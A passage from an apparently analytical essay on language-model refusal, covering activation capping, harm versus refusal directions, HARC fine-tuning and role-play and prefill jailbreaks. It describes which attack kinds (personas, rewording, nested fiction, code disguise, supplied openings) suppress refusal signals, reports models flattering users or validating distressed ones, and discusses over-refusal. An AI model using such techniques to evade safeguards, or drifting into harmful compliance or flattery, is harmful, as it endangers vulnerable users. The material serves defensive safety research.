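- **If h = (1, 5),** the position is 1, which is 2 below the minimum. The formula adds 2 in the direction of v, so h becomes (3, 5).
- **If h = (4, 5),** the position is 4, which is above the minimum, so h stays the same.

In both cases, the second number stays at 5. Capping leaves alone everything about the activations except the position.

The researchers applied the cap at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. On 1,100 prompts that assigned a model a character likely to comply with a harmful request, the cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence hardly changed.

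This is close to a retention test. It also partly avoids the pitfall of forcing a refusal instead of preserving the basis for one, because a model that refused everything would have failed the other tests. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen was still willing to play the broker but refused the unethical requests or suggested ethical alternatives.

None of the four tests was designed to check how the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous, which an overcautious model would be most likely to refuse. The researchers set τ at about the average position of ordinary Assistant replies, so capping raises the many ordinary replies below this average, which goes a little beyond preserving existing behavior. They chose τ and the layers partly because those settings worked well on this kind of prompt.

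### The harmful answers that remain

Capping left about 40 percent of the harmful answers in place. Before any intervention, the role-based prompts produced harmful answers 65 to 89 percent of the time in the three models, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 percent when the models received the harmful question alone. Even at the lowest rate of 65 percent, a 60 percent cut would leave 26 percent, far above the rates for the question alone.

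Each of the main views of these failures can explain the ones that remain after capping. On the fink view, position is only part of the basis of refusal, and the prompt also removed other parts that capping didn't restore. The angel and the demon show that a single number can't capture everything relevant about a character, and Lu and colleagues expect that the model represents some features of the Assistant in ways that no single direction can capture.

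On the masking view, capping preserved the basis of the disposition to refuse, but the instruction to play a harmful character still prevented it from producing a refusal. Alternatively, the models may never have been disposed to refuse some of these requests in this form, even as the Assistant.

The cap may also simply have been too weak. Lu and colleagues chose it as a compromise between safety and performance, and a stricter cap might have prevented more harmful answers but made the model somewhat less capable.

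The evidence on long conversations consists of case studies. In one, a user became convinced that Qwen was becoming conscious, and mentioned that family members were worried. Qwen told the user that they weren't losing touch with reality. In another, Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed the same user messages with capping, Qwen answered the claims about consciousness more cautiously, and Llama recognized the user's distress and suggested contact with other people.

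These replays don't isolate the cap's effect at the dangerous moment. The capped model wrote its own replies from the start, so by the end its context contained safer text than the original conversation did. That text could have kept the later replies safe even if the cap no longer had any effect. A stricter test would keep the original transcript, including the bad replies, and apply the cap only from the final message onward.

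### Facts that flip

A model's representation of what is true can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to tell from the activations of Gemma 3 27B whether a yes-or-no answer was factual. A simple version of the classifier began to label false answers as factual when a user announced an "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers. The researchers therefore added opposite-day examples to its training data so that it would track something more stable than which answer the user wanted.

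Then they replayed a scripted conversation in which an AI model talks about chakras, supposed centers of spiritual energy, and ends up describing itself as a god. Gemma's representations of general scientific facts stayed roughly the same, but for questions about chakras, the classifier now rated false answers as more factual than true ones. After the conversation, Gemma's own accuracy on the chakra questions fell from 78 percent to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99 to 95 percent.

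The verdicts also reversed after a conversation about whether AI is conscious, and it made little difference whether Gemma or another model had written the AI's lines. The representations changed much less after a story clearly presented as fiction.

Lampinen and colleagues think these results fit the idea that the model is playing a role rather than changing its beliefs in any deeper sense. When they gave Gemma a script in which two AI models argued about whether they were conscious, its representations flipped back and forth as the speakers took turns. In the chakra conversation, adding one exchange in which the AI criticized its earlier answers reversed much of the change.

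So the conversation doesn't seem to have erased what the model represented at the start. This is good evidence against a permanent loss, but a finkish loss needn't be permanent. The experiments also concerned facts rather than refusals. Their closest measure of safe behavior was a classifier for ethical answers, and its outputs reversed on opposite day too.

The study also complicates retention tests, because a direction found in short exchanges may not have the same effect at the end of a long one. Pushing Gemma's activations in a direction that normally made it answer "yes" had the opposite effect after the chakra conversation, though not after the one about consciousness. Lu and colleagues located the Assistant Axis from answers to separate questions. If what the axis represents changed during a conversation, capping would hold the wrong property in place, and a failure to restore refusals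 would be weak evidence about what the conversation had removed.

### Has the Assistant lost anything?

When an actor plays a conscientious doctor on Monday and a poisoner on Tuesday, the doctor hasn't lost any scruples, because the actor is playing a different character. If the Assistant is a character too, and a conversation leads the model to play a different one, then perhaps the Assistant still has its disposition to refuse and the new character never had it. The Assistant's disposition would then be neither finked nor masked. Lampinen and colleagues don't draw this conclusion about refusals, but their role-playing interpretation leads naturally to it.

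The scripted argument about consciousness best supports this reading, because it has two clearly separate speakers and each keeps its own opinion while the model switches between them.

Drift is harder to describe in this way because there is no moment when one character replaces another. In one conversation that Lu and colleagues studied, a user confided a traumatic experience to Qwen and gradually withdrew from other people. Qwen's replies changed from sympathy to promises of exclusive companionship. To the user, Qwen would have seemed like the same companion throughout. If a friend became callous over several years, we would say that they had lost a disposition to be kind, not that someone else had taken their place.

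The reading may also be true only by definition. If we count the model as the Assistant only while it refuses, the Assistant never stops refusing. We need another way to identify the character, and position on the Assistant Axis is the obvious candidate. But capped models stayed near the Assistant's position and still gave many harmful answers. Either the Assistant can comply with harmful requests, or having the right position isn't enough to be the Assistant.

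*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes an argument by the writer Nostalgebraist that post-training never defined the Assistant coherently, and that models fill in the character with patterns from their training data. If so, there may be no definite answer to whether a character that has drifted is still the Assistant. This hardly matters to someone in distress, who needs to know how the model will respond in their conversation. Its responses can change whether or not we count it as the same character.

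### What developers report

Developers' own tests show that training can make long conversations safer. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95 percent reliable in long conversations it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported that further updates had improved safe responses in long conversations by 50 percent for suicide and self-harm and by 16 percent for harm to others.

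The second set of updates addressed requests that look innocent unless they are read alongside earlier signs of danger. A long history can therefore make a refusal more likely as well as less likely. In rare, high-risk cases, OpenAI now also carries short safety notes from one conversation to another, so earlier conversations can affect how the model responds in a new one.

Anthropic tested whether Claude could recover when a conversation had already gone wrong. It had newer models continue real conversations about mental health, suicide and self-harm in which older Claude models had sometimes responded badly. This resembles the replayed scripts that Lampinen and colleagues used, because the model is given replies it didn't write as if they were its own. Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 36 percent for the older Opus 4.1.

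How a model continues a conversation evidently depends on its weights as well as the transcript, and developers can change the weights through training. But the improvement doesn't extend to every kind of behavior. In a similar test of whether models would stop flattering a user, Opus 4.5 changed course only 10 percent of the time. Anthropic thinks this reflects a trade-off between warmth and pushback.

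A model's safety in long conversations can also change independently of its safety in short ones. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 handled single harmful requests somewhat worse than recent Claude models but performed about as well as Mythos 5 over several turns. Safety instructions at the start of the conversation helped in both settings.

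### Before the request, or because of it?

When a conversation drifts before a harmful request, the drift has usually removed the model's disposition to refuse by the time the request arrives, much as many-shot examples do before the final request. If the model would already have answered a harmful request at the tenth message, a request at the twentieth can't be what removed the disposition.

The persistent users that Salmani and Lewis simulated are a slightly different case, because they make the harmful request first and the model usually refuses it. When it refuses, the disposition has manifested, so it wasn't finkish with respect to that request. Repeated requests may weaken the disposition, but the earlier ones have already had their effect by the time each new one arrives. We could call the loss finkish only by stretching the stimulus to cover the whole conversation.

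Because a model's position depends mainly on the latest message, a single message can ask for something harmful and also express the kind of distress that moves the model away from the Assistant. The request itself would then cause the move, after it arrived and before the model replied. If the move also removed the basis of refusal, the disposition would be finkish even on the narrow reading of the stimulus. A plainly worded request might instead bring a drifting model back toward the Assistant, and the earlier drift would then matter less than it appears to.

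The copying method that Ding and colleagues used could distinguish these cases. An experimenter could copy a drifting conversation just before the user's harmful message and send a plain version of the same request in the copy. If the model complied in the copy, it had already lost its disposition to refuse such requests. If it refused in the copy but complied in the original, something in the user's message caused it to comply.

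## Single adversarial prompts: what changes inside the model

Of the three kinds of input, a single adversarial prompt is the closest to Martin's electro-fink. The harmful request and the text that disables refusal arrive together, unlike in a conversation that has already drifted, and the model reads both before it writes anything. If we count the whole message as the stimulus, any loss of the disposition to refuse that it causes happens when a fink would cause it.

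To refuse a harmful request, a model has to detect that the request is harmful and then respond to that by refusing. Different prompts interfere at different points in this process, so a message that prevents a refusal doesn't necessarily remove the basis for it.

### Separate signals for harm and refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open models and found, in each model's activations, one direction on which refusal depended. Removing this direction from the activations made the model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

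They also examined an adversarial suffix, a string of text added after the harmful request. The suffix suppressed the refusal direction and shifted the focus of the attention heads that contribute to that direction away from the request. The model's record of the request stayed the same but had less influence on what came next.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) showed in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that a model's representation of harm is distinct from its refusal direction. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after some markers that end the user's turn. When a model mistakenly answered a harmful request, its activations at the end of the request resembled those for harmful requests it refused, but by the end of the prompt they resembled those for harmless requests it answered.

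This could still mean that the model changed its assessment of the request between the two points. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the activations in the harm direction changed the answer from no to yes. Pushing them in the refusal direction generally left it at no, although that push tends to make a model refuse. A model can evidently refuse a request it would classify as harmless, and answer one it would classify as harmful.

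### Three patterns of failure

Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured both signals in prompts that had succeeded in getting harmful answers. They chose three kinds of attack and took their measurements before the model began to reply. In Llama-3.1-8B, each kind had its own pattern:

| Kind of prompt | Harm signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the model a persona | Strong | Weak |
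| Rewords the request to look innocent | Weaker than for harmless requests | Strong |
| Disguises the request as computer code | Weak | Weak |

The patterns were less distinct in Qwen-2.5-7B, where persona prompts and reworded requests both produced moderate to strong signals of each type. So the kind of prompt doesn't determine the internal changes in every model.

The earlier paper *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky, 2024) pointed to a single explanation for different attacks. It found evidence that effective attacks weaken a model's internal harm signal, and that a correction derived from one class of attack also worked against others. The persona prompts are an exception, because Llama's harm signal stayed strong.

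When a persona prompt succeeds in Llama, the link between recognizing harm and refusing fails. Whether the prompt is a fink or a mask depends on the basis of refusal. If the basis is a working link that the conversation had before the prompt, the prompt is a fink because it removed that link. If the basis is the ability to recognize harm, together with the weights that normally turn recognition into refusal, the prompt is a mask because both remain.

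The reworded requests are harder to explain, because the model complied despite a strong refusal signal. The signal may still have been too weak in the layers that matter, or refusal may also need the harm signal, which was missing.

### When a request doesn't register as harmful

Suppose a dog is disposed to bark at strangers but stays quiet when a burglar comes in wearing its owner's coat. The dog is still disposed to bark at people it takes for strangers. The coat didn't mask that disposition, because the dog didn't take the burglar for a stranger. The disposition just wasn't triggered, like the fragility of a glass that nobody has struck.

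A model that fails to recognize a disguised request may be in the same position. If it is disposed to refuse requests it recognizes as harmful, and it doesn't recognize this one, then the stimulus for that disposition hasn't occurred, so the disposition is neither finked nor masked.

But developers want models to refuse requests that *are* harmful, whether or not the model detects the harm. If the stimulus is a harmful request, then the stimulus has occurred and the model has failed to refuse. The disguise might then be a mask that stops the refusal process at its first step. Or the model may never have been disposed to refuse requests in this form, just as the watch was never water-resistant at 40 meters.

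With a disguised request, the second diagnosis is often more plausible. Chua and colleagues write that the prompt "suppresses" the harm signal, which suggests that the signal would otherwise have been there. But if the model has never produced a harm signal for requests in that form, the prompt has nothing to suppress. For a persona prompt, an experimenter can check such a claim by deleting the persona and leaving the request unchanged, but a disguise can't be deleted separately because it is the wording of the request.

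This makes it hard to show that a single prompt finkishly removes safe behavior on the narrow reading, which requires the harmful request itself to cause the loss. Disguised requests could meet this requirement, since the request and its disguise are the same words, but there is little evidence that they make the model lose anything. Persona prompts do seem to interrupt a process that would otherwise lead to refusal, but the interrupting text is separate from the request.

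A weak harm signal could also result from a fault in the measurement. Zhao and colleagues found that the harm direction can vary between categories of risk. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, trained a probe to detect harm in small models. The probe gave an average score of 0.97 to harmful requests from its training collection, but only 0.49 to unsafe requests with different phrasing. Chua and colleagues derived their harm direction from the same collection, so it may not show when a model recognizes harm in unfamiliar wording. A further check would be to ask the model whether the disguised request could cause harm, as Zhao and colleagues did with harmless requests.

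### Training the two signals to act together

If attacks exploit a gap between recognizing harm and refusing, closing the gap should make them less effective. HARC, short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling, is a method of fine-tuning that tries to do this. For each harmful prompt, the training penalizes the model by

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the strengths of the two signals and m is the minimum that each should reach. For example, let m be 0.5. If a harmful prompt produces a harm signal of 0.6 and a refusal signal of 0.1, the penalty is 0 + 0.4, and the model can reduce it only by strengthening the refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the training penalizes either signal for being above zero. It applies similar penalties to the first 32 tokens of the answer, in case the harm becomes detectable only there.

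Chua and colleagues then tested four kinds of attack. The table gives the share that succeeded:

| Kind of attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated rewording | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Disguise as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |
| Average | 43.0% | 9.2% | 63.2% | 13.3% |

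The models also refused fewer harmless prompts that sound dangerous, with refusals falling from 10.9 to 3.5 percent in Llama and from 9.1 to 2.6 percent in Qwen. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples also lowered the attacks' average success rate, to 15.7 percent in Llama and 25.7 percent in Qwen, but it raised refusals of those harmless prompts to 23.9 and 33.9 percent. Coupling the signals therefore seems to have made refusal both more reliable and more selective.

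Training barely helped against requests disguised as code. Chua and colleagues explain that their method strengthens a signal the model already has, and these requests produce hardly any of it. This supports the view that the original models were never disposed to refuse many of these requests. But the penalty is largest when both signals are absent, so the result might also be due to a lack of similar examples in the training data.

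HARC shows that training can strengthen the connection between recognizing harm and refusing. This coupling isn't a retention test, because it changes the weights before the attack arrives. It therefore leaves open whether an attack on the original model removes that connection or blocks its effects. Similarly, Lewis's glassblowers make a joint less likely to break by annealing it, but that doesn't show what happens inside an untreated joint when something hits it.

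### Where role-play weakens the signal

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, followed the harm signal from the request to the start of the answer. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one that had the same topic, form and type of output, and put both into four role-play scenarios. The four models they tested refused 41 to 99 percent of the harmful requests without role-play, depending on the model and the set of requests, but on average no more than about 10 percent with it.

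Because the requests in each pair were so similar, the difference between their activations should mostly reflect harm. Chowdhury and colleagues averaged this difference over many pairs. If r is the average difference without role-play and δ is the average difference with it, the share of the original signal that remains is

(δ · r) / |r|²

As an invented example, suppose r is (4, 0). If role-play changes the difference at the request to (3, 1), the score there is 12/16, or 0.75. If the difference at the start of the answer falls from (4, 0) to (0.4, 0.3), the score there is 1.6/16, or 0.1.

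The actual scores were similar. For one set of requests, the table gives the range across the three models that sometimes still refused during role-play, measured in their later layers:

| Where the signal was measured | Role-play removed the refusal | The model still refused |
|---|---|---|
| At the request | 0.75–0.80 | 0.74–0.83 |
| At the start of the answer | 0.09–0.14 | 0.26–0.30 |

The signal at the request was about as strong when the model complied as when it refused, so a failure to recognize harm can't easily explain the compliance. The signal at the start of the answer was weaker when the model complied. But even when the model still refused, less than a third of the normal signal remained there. Either a refusal needs only a fraction of the signal, or it partly depends on something else.

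Chowdhury and colleagues call this pattern "safety-relay attenuation", but they haven't identified a relay that carries the signal from one place to the other. Some of the signal at the request was also bound to survive, because in a transformer, role-play instructions that come after the request can't change the activations there. The more informative comparison is between answers that begin with a refusal and answers that don't.

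### A repair that restores refusal

Chowdhury and colleagues also tried restoring the part of the signal that role-play had removed, r − δ, by adding it to the model's activations just before the model began its answer. They tested this on harmful requests that the model refused without role-play but not with it. With the best settings, Llama refused all of these requests in all four scenarios. Results for the other models varied more. In Qwen3-14B, adding the signal back raised the refusal rate by 99 percentage points or more in two scenarios but by only 0.2 points in another.

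This resembles a retention test, but the most successful edits all added between 1.5 and 3 times the missing signal, more than was needed to restore the normal one. In the example above, the missing signal r − δ is (3.6, −0.3). Adding it once brings (0.4, 0.3) back to (4, 0), while adding it 1.5 times gives (5.8, −0.15), which is 45 percent above normal in the original direction. Chowdhury and colleagues also chose these settings using the same requests on which they measured the results, and they describe the experiment as exploratory.

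Kwon shows that a restored refusal can be misleading. He studied an attack that supplies the opening words of the model's reply. When he replaced the model's internal state at the start of the reply with an average state from harmful prompts, the model refused every time. It also refused every time when he used an average state from harmless prompts. Almost any large disturbance seems to have stopped the attack from working, so the refusals were not evidence that he had restored the model's original basis for refusing.

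Adding only the harm direction was a fairer test. It restored refusals for 42 percent of requests that Kwon hadn't used to find the direction, compared with 13 percent for random directions of the same size. The harm signal therefore contributes to refusal, but restoring it alone brought back fewer than half of the refusals.

The role-play repair changed the activations only for harmful requests, so it couldn't reveal whether the same edit would make a model refuse harmless ones. Chowdhury and colleagues did test this with a related edit, which moved the activations toward what they would have been without the fictional scenario. The table gives the average change in refusals, in percentage points:

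| Model | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +59.2 | +33.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | +74.6 | +87.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +36.1 | +13.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +13.9 | +0.3 |

In Gemma, the edit mostly forced refusals, which is the main pitfall of a retention test. In Qwen3 it was selective but weak, and Llama and Qwen2.5 fell in between. Some refusals of harmless requests may have been reasonable, because the role-play itself invited dangerous material. Before the edit, an AI judge rated 32 to 43 percent of answers to harmless requests in these scenarios as harmful. But after the edit, Gemma refused 89 percent of harmless requests, far more than those ratings could justify.

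### Did the repair restore the basis?

Even a perfectly selective repair wouldn't settle whether the fink view or the masking view is right. The signal at the start of the answer appears only after the model has read a harmful request, so it is part of the process of refusing and can't be the basis of the disposition to refuse.

The repair is like pushing over the 30th domino in Bird's row, where the 29th is missing. The last domino falls, which proves that the rest of the row is in place, but not that the 29th is back. The strong signal at the request suggests that the early stages of refusal still work during role-play, and the repair suggests that the late stages do too, so something between them has failed.

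A defender of masking can say that if the early and late stages still work during a conversation, most of what refusal requires is intact, and role-play only interrupts the process. A defender of the fink view can reply that the missing middle stage was part of the disposition's basis, so role-play removed part of that basis. Likewise, if the whole row of dominoes has the disposition, taking away the 29th changes the row.

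Chowdhury and colleagues examined this middle stage more closely in Llama. At the start of the answer, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads with the outputs those heads produced when there was no fictional scenario. Harmful answers fell by 56 percentage points, and replacing the outputs of random groups of heads didn't have the same effect. When they did the reverse, giving a prompt without the scenario the three heads' outputs from a prompt with it, harmful answers rose by only 20 points. The scenario's effect on these heads therefore helps to prevent refusal but doesn't explain everything the scenario does. As with the heads that Yin and colleagues switched off, we can't tell from this result whether the heads remove the basis of refusal or block its effects.

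A better retention test would preserve something that was present before the harmful request. Activation capping comes closer to this, because a model has a position on the Assistant Axis before anyone asks it for anything harmful. An experimenter could cap that position during role-play and check whether the signal at the start of the answer returned without being edited directly. If it did, and the model refused only the harmful requests, the role-play probably worked by removing the earlier condition.

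### Recognition that returns too late

A model that fails to detect harm in a request may still detect it in its own answer. Chua and colleagues found that when reworded requests succeeded against Llama, the model's internal harm signal was weak before the reply but strong within the reply's first 32 tokens. With requests disguised as code, the signal returned only partly. They conclude that the model detected the harm too late to change its answer.

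Kwon's experiments provide more direct evidence about timing, though in a much smaller model. He added the harm direction to different parts of a short stretch of text, made up of the opening words that the attack supplied and the next 18 tokens. Adding it throughout restored refusals in 41 percent of cases, and adding it only in the first half worked equally well. Adding it only in the second half restored refusals in only 6 percent, even at double strength. A harm signal that could have produced a refusal at the start had almost no effect a few words later.

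One reason may be that a model tends to continue whatever text is already there. When Kwon blocked the model's attention to the supplied opening, harmful continuations became much rarer, and the same happened in a model that had received no safety training. The opening's influence doesn't seem to depend on a mechanism specific to refusal. Tugby's test for an intrinsic fink requires that it be detachable, and this influence would be hard to detach because, like in-context learning, it comes from something the model does with any text.

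Lewis's circuit-breaker counts as a fink because it acts before the current can electrocute anyone. A late return of recognition is like a breaker that trips after the fatal shock. Such a return is compatible with a finkish loss, because a basis that returns too late to produce a refusal doesn't undo the earlier loss, but it is equally compatible with a mask that wears off.

The comparison is imperfect, because a harmful answer isn't complete after 32 tokens and the model could still prevent much of the harm by stopping. If the request failed to register as harmful, that explains why the model began to comply, but not why it continued once the harm signal returned.

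The late signal may be a response to the opening of the harmful answer, which is in the context by then and is often in plainer language than the request. A model could be disposed to refuse harmful requests without being disposed to abandon a harmful answer partway through. Millière's evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply makes this plausible. If so, the model never had a disposition to stop partway through an answer on recognizing harm, so the prompt didn't remove one.

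HARC's penalties on the first 32 tokens of the answer were meant to train such a disposition. But versions of the method that trained only on the prompt or only on the answer reduced harmful replies about as much as the full version. Training on the answer can evidently help, but the success rates don't show whether the trained models stop partway through harmful answers or refuse from the start.
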